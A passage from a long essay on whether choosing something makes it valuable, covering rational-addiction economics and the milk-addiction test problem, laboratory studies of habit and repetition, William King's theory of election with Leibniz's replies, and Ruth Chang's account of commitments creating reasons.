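Some of what he reports fits the economists' account. He dreads losing his pleasures, and his repeated "presently" could mean that stopping would be too painful this week. But he also says he was certain that giving up his old life was better, and by then he presumably knew what he would lose. The theory doesn't allow for a person who judges that stopping is best, all things considered, and carries on anyway. In this it resembles the intellectualism of Godfrey of Fontaines, and it has the same weakness, since an economist can always take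 an addict's failure to stop as proof that stopping was not worth it to the addict.

### Smoking, and the trouble with milk

Becker and Murphy make a testable prediction. If people plan ahead, they should smoke less today when they expect cigarette prices to rise, because a large stock of past smoking will be less useful to them once cigarettes are expensive. People who ignore the future would not respond until the price changed.

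Their paper cites some evidence that smokers look ahead. By 1975, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, cigarette consumption per head was down by an estimated 34 per cent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the health damage was decades away for them. This is good evidence against the idea that smokers care only about the present, but weaker evidence for the much more demanding idea that they carry out a consistent lifetime plan.

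The standard statistical test came later. Earlier studies of cigarette demand had tested whether people's past consumption helps explain their present consumption. In a 1994 study described in *Panel Data Models with Nonadditive Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2012), Becker, Grossman and Murphy added future consumption to the equation. If smokers expect to smoke more next year, perhaps because a tax is about to fall, they have more reason to build up the stock now. Becker and his colleagues found that future consumption had a significant effect on present consumption, and took this as support for the theory. Economists have since applied similar models to other habits, including the overuse of social media and regular hand-washing, according to *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024).

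In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst applied the standard test for rational addiction to Canadian figures for milk, eggs and oranges. All three appeared to be addictive, and milk appeared to be more addictive than cigarettes.

Auld and Grootendorst attribute Canadians' apparent milk addiction to a flaw in the test, which goes wrong when consumption changes slowly for any reason. A family with small children buys a lot of milk every year, so its purchases in one year are a good guide to its purchases in the others, even if drinking milk has no effect on how much anyone wants it. Using simulated data, they showed that either this steadiness or a small amount of feedback from demand to prices is enough to produce a false positive.

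Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, think the usual equation is at fault and the theory can still be tested. Any optimal plan must satisfy this equation, but so do many paths that are not optimal, including some on which consumption explodes. They replace it with an equation for the optimal path, which relates present consumption to past consumption and to past, present and future prices. Future consumption drops out, so evidence of planning has to come from a response to future prices. When they reanalysed the same Canadian data, cigarettes fitted the theory of rational addiction. Milk consumption looked like a habit, but there was no sign that milk drinkers were looking ahead.

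This deals with the planning part of the milk problem, but it doesn't establish that drinking milk makes people want more of it. Dragone and Raggi point out that their equation for steady but non-addictive consumption has the same form as the equation for a habit in people who ignore the future. The family with small children and a family that has grown fond of milk could therefore have the same consumption figures.

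The test also cannot show whether smokers endorse what they do. Dragone and Raggi note that the economists Gruber and Kőszegi extended the model to people with imperfect self-control, who plan to cut down and then fail to. These people also respond to announced tax increases, and consumption data offer no sharp way to distinguish them from people who keep to their plans. The results that support Becker and Murphy could therefore include smokers like Augustine.

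### Repeating a choice without liking it more

Sales figures record only what people buy. To find out whether repeating a choice also makes people value what they chose more, researchers have to ask them and separate the effects of repetition from those of reward. This is difficult because people mostly repeat what has gone well. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed separate laws for reward and repetition more than a century ago. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, his well-known law of effect states that people repeat actions that lead to rewards, while his neglected law of exercise states that they tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward.

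Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied the two separately. They trained 220 people over five days. In one task, participants saw two geometric shapes at a time and had 800 milliseconds to pick one. Each shape earned a fixed number of points, which participants could exchange for money, and after every choice they saw what both shapes were worth.

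Suppose a pentagon and a circle were each worth five points. In each session, the pentagon appeared 30 times beside a shape worth three points and 10 times beside one worth seven. The circle appeared 10 times beside a shape worth three and 30 times beside one worth seven. Anyone trying to earn points would choose the pentagon about 30 times a session and the circle about 10 times, although the two were equally valuable. At the end of the five days, participants had to choose between the pentagon and the circle for the first time since learning what each was worth. They also rated how much they liked each shape from 0 to 100, as they had before the training.

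A second task gave no points. A blue frame appeared around one of two abstract figures, and participants had to select that figure as fast as they could. For one pair of figures, the frame marked the same figure in 80 per cent of the trials. In the test afterwards, participants could choose freely.

| Effect of having chosen something more often | Shapes worth points | Figures without reward |
|---|---|---|
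| Chose it more often in the test | Yes | Yes |
| Responded faster | Yes | No clear effect |
| Liked it more | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The effect on choice was real but modest. For the shapes, it was about a tenth as large as the effect of the points. The evidence for the unrewarded figures was weaker (p = 0.039), and Nebe and colleagues admit that some participants may have found following the instructions rewarding in itself.

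Participants went back to the shape they had chosen more often, but they did not like it measurably better. The scale could detect changes in liking, because participants did come to like the shapes that earned more points. The study was also large enough that it would very probably have detected a small effect.

Nebe and colleagues give a good reason to question the common practice in economics of inferring what people value from what they choose. By that standard, people who pick the pentagon over an equally rewarding circle value the pentagon more. But if repetition can change what people do without changing how much they like it, then the growing consumption in Becker and Murphy's model need not come from growing value, and might come partly from a tendency to do the same thing again. Modelling work in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time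 pressure* also suggests this. It finds that people learn habitual sequences of actions through repetition alone, and that these get stronger with more repetitions.

Nebe and colleagues also used a task that comes closer to a case where the original good disappears. Psychologists have long known that extensively trained animals may keep working for a reward that has lost its value, a result that *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* traces to early studies of habit. In the human version, participants pressed a button to earn two snacks and then ate as much as they liked of one. They then rated that snack as less pleasant than before, but kept pressing for it at much the same rate.

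This experiment has problems as an example of people continuing to choose something they no longer value. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, each test block lasted only 20 seconds, and the experimenters told participants that they were still earning the snacks, so some may have wanted them for later. Other laboratories have failed to find the effect with this task. People who persisted with the unwanted snack were also not especially likely to favour the often-chosen shapes. Scores on the different tasks were nearly unrelated, and they didn't match participants' reports of their everyday habits. Perhaps "habit" refers to several processes, or some of these tasks measure it badly.

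*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) reports nine tasks with 351 people and a reanalysis of six earlier datasets. Participants learned about options in separate groups, then chose between options from different groups. They favoured options they had chosen more often before, as in the earlier experiment by Nebe and colleagues. Unlike in that experiment, they also valued those options more highly, and they were less uncertain about them.

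The difference may depend on what participants knew. In the earlier study, the shapes had fixed point values, which participants learned over hundreds of trials. Wagner and colleagues used rewards that varied from trial to trial, and participants had only 60 to 80 trials to learn. It is hard to be sure how good an option is when it gives a reward seven times in ten, so someone who has often chosen it may take her own choices as a sign that it is good. This change in belief could explain why repetition raised the value of uncertain options but not the value of a pentagon that participants knew was worth five points. Neither study tested this explanation directly or settled whether a single choice can change an option's value, which later experiments with snacks have tried to measure.

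## William King and Leibniz: whether choosing a thing makes it good

William King (1650–1729), the Anglican bishop of Derry in Ireland and later archbishop of Dublin, thought that a single choice was enough to make a thing good for the chooser. In 1702 he published *De origine mali*, a Latin book on how there can be evil in a world that a good God made. Its last chapter is the fullest classic defence of value-conferring voluntarism. King called an act of free choice an *election*, and he held that the thing elected becomes good for the chooser because electing it makes it pleasing to her.

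The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz devoted an appendix of the *Theodicy* (1710, English edition 1951) to King's book. He largely agreed with its first four chapters but thought the doctrine of the fifth impossible. According to *William King et la critique leibnizienne de la théorie des élections* (Lizotte, 2017), later commentators have mostly used this appendix to understand Leibniz and have taken his criticisms of King for granted.

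### The two views King rejected

In *An Essay on the Origin of Evil*, Edmund Law's 1731 English translation, King defines moral evils as the troubles that people bring on themselves or others through wrong elections, or choices. This raises the question of why God let people choose at all. Law complains in his preface that most writers blame sin on the abuse of free will without showing that free will is worth having. King therefore needed to explain how freedom makes people better off even though they misuse it.

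One view King rejected is that the goods people see in things determine what they will. He says its defenders recognise three kinds of good. A *pleasant* thing satisfies an appetite directly. A *profitable* thing, such as a bitter medicine, leads to something pleasant. An *honest* thing is what reason prefers after considering every appetite and the future. On this view, a woman with sound legs and nothing in her way is free to walk, because she will walk if she wills to, but she has no such freedom over what she wills. In a passage quoted on the website Information Philosopher, King explains that these philosophers think pleasure or uneasiness determines the will, and that both come from things outside its power.

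Leibniz lists several objections King made to this. The wicked would be unlucky rather than guilty. A rogue would differ from a sick man only in that threats can correct the rogue. Gratitude would be a way of seeking another favour. Worst of all, people's happiness would depend on outside things, which will never all suit anybody.

Leibniz replied that King had confused Thomists, who think that reasons move the will, with Spinozists, who think that nothing could have happened otherwise. Leibniz held that people always follow their strongest impression of good or evil, which may be a confused one that they do not notice. It is certain that they will follow it, but doing the opposite would not be a contradiction, so reasons "incline without necessitating". This may answer the charge of necessity, but it is a weaker answer to King's worry about happiness, since a woman who is certain to follow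 her strongest impression still depends on how things appear to her. Leibniz answers that worry by saying that God has made virtue sufficient for happiness.

The usual alternative was the medieval voluntarists' view that people can choose against their own judgement. Pearce (2019), in *William King on Free Will*, shows why King disliked this too. Suppose that the value of each option is fixed before anyone chooses, and that a woman has judged the options correctly. If free will is the power to depart from her judgement, it can only get her something worse, and she would be better off without it.

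King avoided both views by denying that all value is fixed before the choice. If choosing a thing adds to its value, then the value things already have does not determine what an agent chooses, and the power to choose does her some good.

### How an election is meant to work

King takes God's first choice as his model. As Leibniz reports the argument, God needs nothing and has no appetites, so nothing he might create can help or harm him, and he is indifferent to every possible creature before he chooses. He has to determine himself. In choosing, he creates something like an appetite for what he has chosen, and creatures are good because he chose them. He then wishes to abide by his choice, just as if a natural inclination had led him to it.

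Human beings differ from God because they already have appetites. King thinks that hunger and thirst, for example, are useful because they drive animals to look for food. So when a person elects something, she adds to a stock of natural goods and evils or works against it. Leibniz attributes a sum to King that shows how this is supposed to go. A person's condition contains two degrees of natural evil. By electing it, she gives it six degrees of good:

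−2 + 6 = 4

She now has four degrees of net good, although nothing in her circumstances has changed.

The sum is easier to assess alongside an alternative. Suppose running, with its sore knees, is worth −2 to the runner by nature, staying at home is worth 1, and choosing either one always adds 6.

| | By nature | If she elects running | If she elects staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of running | −2 | 4 | −2 |
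| Value of staying at home | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The best she could get without the power of election is 1, but with it she gets 4 even if she elects the option that is worse by nature. So on these numbers King has answered the complaint that free will is only a faculty for going wrong. His answer depends on the bonus being large. If election added only one degree, running would be worth −1, and she would have done better to have no choice and stay at home.

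The table also shows that natural goods still matter. When the bonus is the same for every option, it cancels out, and choosing to stay at home is better by the same three degrees as before the bonus.

### Wrong elections

King did think that some elections are wrong. According to Leibniz, he lists five kinds of thing that people should not elect:

- things that are impossible
- things that are inconsistent
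- things that are harmful
- things that are contrary to God's will
- things that other people have already taken

King traces such choices to ignorance, negligence, changing one's mind too readily, stubbornness, bad habits and persistent appetites.

Most of this list makes sense if people benefit from an election only when they get what they elected. A man who sets his heart on a house that someone else owns makes the house very good for him, and he is more miserable because he can't have it. Harmful things are harder to explain this way. If running would be harmful whether or not anyone elected it, then election does not create all value, and King must think that it adds to value that already exists.

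King advises people to adapt their choices to things, since things hardly ever adapt themselves to people. Leibniz took this advice as an admission that true ideas of good and evil should guide the will. Leibniz is right about harmful things, but a person can follow the rest of the advice without first finding any good in a thing, because she only has to check that she can get it.

Pearce and Galvagni disagree about whether an election can be unreasonable. Pearce maintains that for King every election is "with reason". Galvagni's later paper, *William King on election, reason, and desire* (2023), takes King at his word that some elections are reasonable and others are not. Pearce's reading is understandable, because if electing a thing makes it good, anyone who has elected something has a reason to pursue it. But the table shows how Galvagni could be right. Once the runner has elected running,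 she has a reason to run, yet she could have made a better election and had reason to.

They also disagree about what happens between an election and an action. Pearce objects that King "never explicitly describes the process whereby election leads to action". This matters because a person might make running good for herself and still not get out of bed. Galvagni replies that King suggests enough about the process that nobody needs to invent one for him. The comparison with God suggests that election may create a desire, which then moves her as hunger would. In that case, a natural desire could presumably oppose the elected one. According to Leibniz, King holds that no natural appetite can overcome the power of election, so he must think that appetites can tempt people into wrong elections without forcing them.

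Pearce also concludes that King's theory starts from the idea that people should seek happiness but supports a strong duty to respect each person's self-determination. If a man has chosen to spend his life collecting beetles, someone who stops him deprives him of a real good, even if nobody else can see any value in it.

### King's evidence

King offers three arguments that people have this power. They feel it in themselves. They find signs of it in their lives, for example when they resist an appetite or come to enjoy what once displeased them. And no other cause can explain some of the things they do.

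Leibniz dismisses the appeal to feeling because people do not notice everything that inclines them. If they notice nothing, that does not show that nothing is there. He compares this to the way many people think that air is nothing when there is no wind.

King's argument from unexplained behaviour is more interesting. He points to people who ignore their friends, their conscience, torture, death and even hell to pursue follies that, he says, have nothing to make them good except that people have freely chosen them. He cites an atheist who would rather suffer martyrdom than give up his atheism. The example is well chosen, since such a man expects no reward after death and could save himself by recanting. King adds that vanity and stubbornness in otherwise sensible people need the same explanation, and that ambition, avarice and the passion for gambling get all their force from election.

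Leibniz thought the atheist must be someone like Lucilio Vanini, a philosopher who was tried at Toulouse. But Vanini disowned atheism until the court convicted him. When someone asked him whether there was a God, he plucked some grass and quoted a line of Latin meaning that even this proved it. He declared himself an atheist only when he saw no chance of a pardon and had nothing to lose by saying so.

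Leibniz then supposes that an atheist really did give himself up to torture, and he thinks vanity could be motive enough. Vanity can become this strong in a young man who enjoys great applause after some public success. The pleasure makes him sensitive to reputation, and he thinks day and night about whatever feeds this passion, until he is ready to die for it. He knows he will not hear what people say about him afterwards, but imagining it beforehand makes a strong impression on him. Leibniz also mentions a tutor at the court of Osnabrück who held his arm in a flame, and nearly got gangrene, to show that his mind was stronger than pain.

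Given these explanations, King can no longer claim that *only* election could account for such people, but election may still play a part. Leibniz presumably could not check what was going on in the tutor's mind, and someone determined to find a motive such as vanity will usually find one.

### Could anyone elect to be perfectly happy?

Pearce holds that King's theory escapes all of Leibniz's objections. Some of these objections are to the claim that nothing settles a free choice in advance, and others are to the claim that choosing a thing makes it good. They have to be considered separately, because someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

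Leibniz replies that King's sum is all very well but unfortunately impossible. To give an object six degrees of goodness, people would have to be able to change their tastes or the things themselves whenever they liked, as if they could order lead to become gold. If they could do that, they would not have to stop at six, because nothing seems to limit a power that depends on no reasons and no facts about the object. They could give their condition all the goodness conceivable and be perfectly happy through hail and snow. Leibniz asks whether people who believe in this power are any less envious or afraid than others, and says he would rather King had proved his point by experience than by counting.

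Part of this argument needs more support. Someone may be able to walk in any direction for no reason and still be unable to walk at a hundred miles an hour. In the same way, a person might be free to elect anything and yet be able to add only a limited amount of good to it. King insists that every created being is limited, so he could say that its power to confer value is limited as well. He could also point to his list of wrong elections, since a person who elects health and stays ill has not been made happy by her election.

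But she could elect whatever she already has. A prisoner could elect his cell, and nobody could take it from him. King's advice to adapt one's choices to things even seems to recommend this. Some people do make peace with terrible conditions, but seldom quickly, and many never do. The objection does not refute the idea that choice confers value, but King needs to explain how much value a choice can confer and why, because his sum depends on a number that he has no evident way to justify. The contemporary philosopher Ruth Chang has a more restricted theory, in which a commitment creates reasons only when the facts about the options do not settle the matter.

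### Does every choice need a prior disposition?

King argues that a truly active being determines itself, so objects cannot determine it and it must be indifferent to them until it chooses. Leibniz rejects nearly every step. He replies that something can be active and still be directed by something else, as a ship moves by its own force while the helm directs it. He adds that a person is moved by her idea of the object, which is already part of her.

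He then gives an argument that no choice can come from pure indifference:

1. An action must arise from some disposition to do it. Otherwise anything could come from anything.
2. If a person already has the disposition, she is not indifferent.
3. If she gives herself the disposition, she needs an earlier disposition to do that.
4. However far back one goes, one never finds her indifferent.

A voluntarist will reject the first step. He can say that the runner's general power to choose explains why she makes some choice, and that nothing further explains why she chose running over staying at home. Leibniz thinks this violates the principle of sufficient reason, according to which nothing happens without a reason why it is so and not otherwise. Scotus would not have found this objection persuasive, given his definition of a free will.

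It is more awkward for King, because he relies on the same principle himself. Earlier in the book, as part of his case for the existence of God, he argues that an endless series of earlier motions cannot explain a body's motion, since the whole series would have no reason. Leibniz points out that if some things may happen for no reason, an atheist can say that motion is one of them. King could answer that the chooser herself is the reason for her choice, as God is the reason for the world. But that would not explain why she chose one thing over another.

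Leibniz adds that indifference would undermine the responsibility it was supposed to protect. If a good act comes from nothing in a person's character, she did it by luck and has no reason to be proud of it. Philosophers still raise this objection against theories of free will. Pearce thinks King's theory meets the two conditions commonly thought necessary for freedom, that the agent is the source of her act and that she could have done otherwise. The theory clearly meets the second, but Leibniz doubts that a person can be the source of an act that nothing about her explains.

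On Lizotte's reading, King rejects absolute indifference as firmly as he rejects necessity, and the impression that he accepted it comes from Leibniz. Lizotte defends King by distinguishing primary elections from secondary ones. If only primary elections lack a prior reason, then people have reasons for much of what they choose. For example, a woman who has elected to be a runner has an excellent reason to elect good shoes, though the problem of luck would remain for her election to be a runner.

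None of this bears on whether choosing a thing makes it good. Even if Leibniz is right and some small, unnoticed inclination led her to choose running, the choice might still have made running better for her than it was before.

### God's first choice, and Sartre

Leibniz has a different objection to King's account of God. He holds that God's ideas of all possible things already contain those things' perfections and imperfections. No act of will made six the smallest number that equals the sum of its proper divisors, or made six equal circles fit exactly round a seventh. Leibniz thinks that God can likewise see the goodness of creatures before he chooses.

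Leibniz's mathematical examples do little to help his case, because King can agree that six circles fit around a seventh and still deny that this is *good* until somebody cares about it. Leibniz does better when he asks whether God could be indifferent to the pain of sentient creatures, or whether God would have acted justly in resolving to condemn the innocent. If nothing has value before God's choice, it is hard to say what would have been wrong with a world of devils and monsters, since it would have been good if God had chosen it.

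King seems not to have accepted this. He says that God created the world to communicate his goodness and, having decided to create human beings, gave them every possible advantage out of infinite goodness. Leibniz points out that these advantages do not follow from human nature, so giving them to people took a further choice. If God made that choice from indifference, people are well off by accident, but if he made it from goodness, their good mattered to him before he chose it, and he was never indifferent.

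King could reply that God's first election was to value the good of creatures, and that everything else followed from it. That would be consistent, but he would have to admit that God had no reason to elect this over its opposite, which is not what most people mean by infinite goodness. This is Leibniz's strongest objection to King's theology. It is weaker against his account of human beings, who have natural appetites and so never face a world in which nothing matters to them.

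N. G. E. Harris (1987), in *Creating Values*, compared King with the twentieth-century existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre, who denied that people find values already in existence and thought that in choosing something they affirm its value. But Sartre had no God, so his human beings are in roughly the position of King's God before the creation. King's human beings, by contrast, get hungry and can make elections that are harmful or contrary to God's will, and their elections add to goods and evils that they did not make.

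### Attention, custom and suppressed thoughts

King and Leibniz agree that people often come to like what they once disliked, but Leibniz says the true reason is attention and custom. After a while, people stop minding a degree of heat or cold that used to bother them, and workmen's hands grow hard enough to handle things that would burn other people's. He says that these changes take time and that nobody would attribute them to an act of choice. He also tells a joke in which a kitchen maid burns herself and wonders how anyone will be able to endure purgatory, and another maid replies that one grows used to everything.

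When a change goes beyond physical toughening, he says, people suppress the thought of a thing's bad qualities and dwell on whatever suits their tastes. Or they associate the thing with something else so often that the association comes to seem part of it. A man may hate a good food all his life because he found something nasty in it as a child, or find a physical defect attractive because it reminds him of someone he loved. A man who tells an invented story often enough may end up believing it.

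Leibniz had also known people who changed their religion for worldly advantage, such as a position or an income, and afterwards became sincerely convinced that they had been right. They then valued their new religion because they believed it was true, so their preference for it might well have survived the loss of that advantage. Presumably they would not have come to believe it was true if they had not first chosen it.

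Leibniz concedes more to King here than his tone suggests. He says that errors are never strictly voluntary, but that the will often contributes to them indirectly because people enjoy some thoughts and avoid others. So a person's choices can change how good a thing looks to her, which may lead her to choose it again. Such a choice would reinforce itself through an ordinary psychological process. But Leibniz denies that the thing has become any better. In his view, the convert has a changed opinion, which is true or false regardless of how he came to hold it.

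This is a good objection to King's evidence. If attention and custom can explain why people come to like what they have chosen, their liking it does not show that they have a special power to confer value. The objection leaves open whether they have such a power, but the two accounts differ in ways one could look for. Custom works slowly, whereas an election should make its object pleasing at once. A liking that depends on suppressing certain thoughts should also weaken when the person has to face them. On King's account, the runner could give her full attention to her sore knees and her cardiologist's advice and still have her six degrees of good.

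### Why people cling to a choice

Leibniz denies that stubbornness supports King's view, though it looks like King's best case, since a stubborn person seems to go on valuing a thing just because she chose it. He says a stubborn person has made a wrong choice and also has a disposition to persevere in it, which needs its own explanation. In his account, she sees some good in sticking to the choice, or imagines some evil in changing. She may have made the choice lightly but have stronger reasons for keeping to it. Some moralists even teach that people should abide by their choices so as not to be, or seem, inconstant.

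Leibniz also explains how such a disposition sustains itself. The person finds the thought of changing unpleasant, so she turns her attention away from it. She therefore never examines her choice, and she sticks to it. He thinks this is the most common way people become stubborn.

Leibniz then objects that, on King's own theory, the more indifferent a person was when she chose, the more lightly she chose, and the more easily she should be able to change her mind. If she keeps to her choice, something besides the choice must be holding her to it, such as vanity, habit or interest.

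King would say that there is something else, the good that the choice conferred. Whether this is enough depends on the alternatives. Suppose that running and staying at home are both worth 0 by nature, and that electing either one raises its worth to 6. Once the runner has elected running, she has nothing to gain by switching, and a little trouble in switching would be enough to keep her running. A conferred good could therefore hold a preference in place between equal options. In the earlier table, however, staying at home was better by nature. There, running is worth 4 to her after she elects it, but staying at home would be worth 7 if she elected it instead, assuming she can confer the same six degrees of good on either. The conferred good does not explain why she keeps running in this case, which is the kind that people call stubborn.

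So Leibniz's objection succeeds on the point King most needed to defend. King counts fickleness among the causes of wrong elections, which suggests he knew that people can withdraw an election as freely as they make it. He says of God only that he will wish to abide by his choice once he has made it. King does not derive this wish from God's indifference, and Leibniz would ask where it comes from.

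King wondered whether the damned cling to their misery in this way. He suggested they might be fools who congratulate themselves on their false judgements and enjoy finding fault with God's will, as envious and peevish people seem to enjoy their own troubles. Leibniz admitted to having had similar thoughts. He recalled a fable in which the Devil refuses a pardon that a hermit brings him from God, and an Austrian nobleman's motto, "the more lost, the less repentant". Unlike most medieval explanations of the demons' obstinacy, this one does not require God to keep anyone's will fixed. But the damned in King's account gain something by persisting, the pleasure of thinking themselves right, which Leibniz would call vanity.

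To answer the objection, King would have to say that electing a thing includes committing to it, so that a person who elects running gives up some of her freedom to elect something else tomorrow. He would then have to explain how the commitment binds her if she made it for no reason and can make another.

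## Choosing a career: whether a commitment can create reasons

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the will a more limited power than King did. She thinks people can sometimes create reasons for themselves by committing to something.

Her main example in *Hard Choices* (2017) is the choice of a career. Suppose Daniel has to choose between law school and graduate study in philosophy. Law would give him the financial security he craves, and philosophy would give him a life of intellectual excitement. After thinking about it for months and asking people he trusts, he still can't say that either career would be better for him.

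### Neither better nor equal

It would be natural to conclude that the two careers are equally good for Daniel. Chang tests this with what she calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose the law career gets slightly better, because it now comes with a higher salary. If the careers had been equally good, law would now be ahead and Daniel should choose it. But he may find that he still can't call law the better career. Let *L* be the law career, *L+* the same career with the higher salary, and *P* philosophy:

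1. *L* is neither better nor worse than *P*.
2. *L+* is better than *L*.
3. *L+* is not better than *P*.
4. If *L* and *P* were equally good, anything better than *L* would also be better than *P*.
5. So *L* and *P* are not equally good.

Daniel may be wrong to think that *L+* is no better than *P*, because one career could be better without his being able to tell which. Chang answers this objection with cases in which people can hardly be mistaken. A woman tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier than the other. She finds the pie tastier with whipped cream, but still no tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on how things taste to her right now, so ignorance doesn't explain her judgement.

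That works for desserts, but Daniel can't try out thirty years of legal practice before choosing, and either career may change what he enjoys. Chang says he needs only *practical certainty*, which is enough confidence to act on given the stakes. A man on his way to work may be sure enough that he turned off the kitchen lights, but he would need to be much surer that he hadn't left his baby in a hot car. By this standard, choosing a career takes a lot of confidence, and many people in Daniel's position don't have it. The argument therefore supports the claim that some options are neither better, worse nor equal, but it gives weaker support for saying this of any particular pair of careers.

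Such options might instead be impossible to compare. Chang objects that people could not then choose between them rationally, as they seem to do when choosing a career. The philosopher John Broome favours another view, that it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang replies that Daniel could then settle the matter arbitrarily, and his choice would not really be hard.

She herself proposes that the careers are *on a par*. Daniel can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She explains this by asking two questions about the difference in value between a pair of options.

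| How the options relate | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| They are equally good | No | No |
| They are on a par | No | Yes |

According to Chang, a difference can have some size but favour neither option because values have qualities as well as quantities. A teacher may give a B both to an original but poorly developed essay and to a solid one that only repeats what the class covered. The essays are roughly similar in overall merit, but their merits are so different in kind that it would be strange to call the difference between them zero. Many people assume that if two things can be compared, either one is better or they are equal. Chang's *Three Dogmas of Normativity* counts this among the unexamined assumptions that philosophers make about value.

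Parity also differs from equality. Philosophy is on a par with law at either salary, even though law is better at the higher one.

### Given reasons and will-based reasons

Daniel's *given reasons* come from facts about the options and don't depend on what he wills. When they leave law and philosophy on a par, Chang says that they have "run out", and she thinks he can then either drift or commit. He can *drift* into law because it is the easiest path or because it would please his parents, without really standing behind either consideration. Drifting isn't irrational, since he has no stronger reason to do anything else. Or he can *commit* to some feature of one career. If he commits to the financial security of law, he gains a *will-based reason* to become a lawyer, which may give him most reason, all things considered, to choose law.

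In this theory, reasons have two sources, the facts and the will, so Chang calls it *hybrid voluntarism*. It is a limited form of value-conferring voluntarism.

Security was already one of Daniel's given reasons, so he may seem to be counting it twice. Chang replies in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* that one fact can provide two reasons if they come from different sources, much as one apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force.

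What does Daniel do when he commits? Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, reaches her answer mostly by elimination:

- He isn't forming a belief that law is especially valuable, because he can decide to commit but can't decide to believe.
- He isn't acquiring a desire. A middle-aged man may be committed to his morning exercises and have no desire to do them.
- He isn't making a promise, because nobody else has to know.
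- He isn't forming an intention, because he may have nothing in particular in mind to do.

She concludes that committing is an act of will in which a person says, in effect, "Let this be a reason!" She compares this to inventing a word. A teacher who wants a short term for papers that are clear, interesting and insightful can declare that "glig" has that meaning, and from then on it does, at least for her.

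The comparison makes the idea less strange, but inventing a word is an easier case. The teacher can hardly be wrong about what her new word means, whereas Daniel could presumably be wrong about whether he has a reason to become a lawyer.

Chang therefore also argues against the more ordinary explanation, that some general principle gives a reason to anyone who makes a commitment. On that explanation, the reason would come from the principle and not from Daniel's will. But committing, as she describes it, is an attempt to create a reason by willing it. The principle would then give people reasons for attempting the impossible, and nobody who understood this could rationally make a commitment. The argument depends heavily on her description of committing. Someone who thinks Daniel's commitment is just a settled plan together with strong feelings about law will deny that he is trying to create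 a reason.

### What the will cannot change

In *Grounding practical normativity*, Chang (2013) argues that given reasons come first, in that they determine when people can create will-based reasons and limit what those reasons can do. She imagines someone who can either give his holiday bonus to Oxfam or buy a new laptop. If the given reasons are on a par, he can commit to the laptop's extra speed, and buying it may become what he has most reason to do.

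Suppose instead that his given reasons favour Oxfam, though not by any exact amount. Chang thinks he can still create a reason to buy the laptop. His reasons overall will then favour Oxfam less strongly, but he should still give the money to Oxfam.

If the strength of every reason could be stated in exact units, the will would have no room to add anything, and Chang accepts that her theory would then apply to nothing. She doubts that many reasons are like this. Chang (2020) later concludes in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that people can create reasons "pretty much all the time".

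### Two similar people with different reasons

Suppose Daniel has a friend, Simon, with the same abilities, tastes, debts and offers. Daniel commits to the security of law, and Simon commits to the excitement of philosophy. On Chang's theory, Daniel now has most reason to be a lawyer and Simon has most reason to be a philosopher, and neither has misjudged anything. Chang similarly imagines herself and a double who start with the same given reasons. One takes seeing a rare steam train as a reason, the other takes seeing a rare stamp as one, and they end up with most reason to spend their free time differently. Chang says people make their own *rational identities* in this way, meaning the sort of person each would be if they always did what they had most reason to do.

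A simpler explanation is that both careers were reasonable, and Daniel chose one and Simon chose the other. This explanation doesn't require will-based reasons. Chang's theory adds that Simon, once he has committed, would be making a mistake if he chose law.

Chang supports this further claim with a puzzle about deliberation. Someone choosing between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist may be practically certain that her reasons have run out, yet it still seems sensible for her to keep thinking. It would seem silly if she were choosing between chicken pie and roast squab for dinner. Chang argues that people who keep thinking about careers are deciding which reasons to create, no longer looking for them, and that careers usually matter to who they are in a way that dinners don't.

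This is a good description of how some people choose. But a person who is still agonising over a career probably suspects that she has missed something. Chang's puzzle arises only if she is practically certain that she hasn't, and that certainty is hard to reach when so much is at stake.

### Deciding to do something wrong

Suppose Daniel has become a lawyer, and he decides to shred a letter that a court has ordered his firm to hand over. If deciding to do something gave people a reason to do it, Daniel would gain a reason to shred the letter just by deciding to. Philosophers call creating a reason in this way *bootstrapping*, and most of them regard it as illegitimate.

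The philosopher Michael Bratman made this objection in the 1980s, and Chang accepts it for intentions. A man's intention to cut off his thumb at noon gives him no reason to do it. But Bratman allows that intentions can change people's reasons indirectly, through what he calls snowball effects. For example, someone who has already driven halfway to a shop may have more reason to go there than he had at home.

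Broome also denies that intentions are reasons, and he has an explanation of why they can seem to be. An intention demands consistency. If Daniel intends to shred the letter and believes that he must first get the key to the filing room, he is inconsistent unless he intends to get the key. There are two ways to understand this demand:

- *As a reason:* if Daniel intends to shred the letter, then he has a reason to get the key.
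- *As a requirement:* Daniel must make it true that, if he intends to shred the letter, he intends to get the key.

Broome accepts the requirement but denies that Daniel's plan gives him a reason to carry it out. Daniel can meet the requirement by going for the key or by giving up his plan, and the requirement doesn't favour either. Similarly, once he has decided on law, he is inconsistent if he does nothing about becoming a lawyer, but he can resolve this by dropping the decision. On Broome's view, then, choosing law gives Daniel no more reason to be a lawyer than he had before.

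Chang thinks that commitments can create reasons and intentions can't, so she has to explain what happens when someone commits to something wrong. She discusses a Mafioso who wills himself a reason to shoot off his rival's kneecaps. The philosopher G. A. Cohen used this sort of case against Christine Korsgaard, who bases all practical reasons on the will. Chang replies that the Mafioso's given reasons are against the shooting, and will-based reasons can never override given ones. The same would apply to Daniel and the letter.

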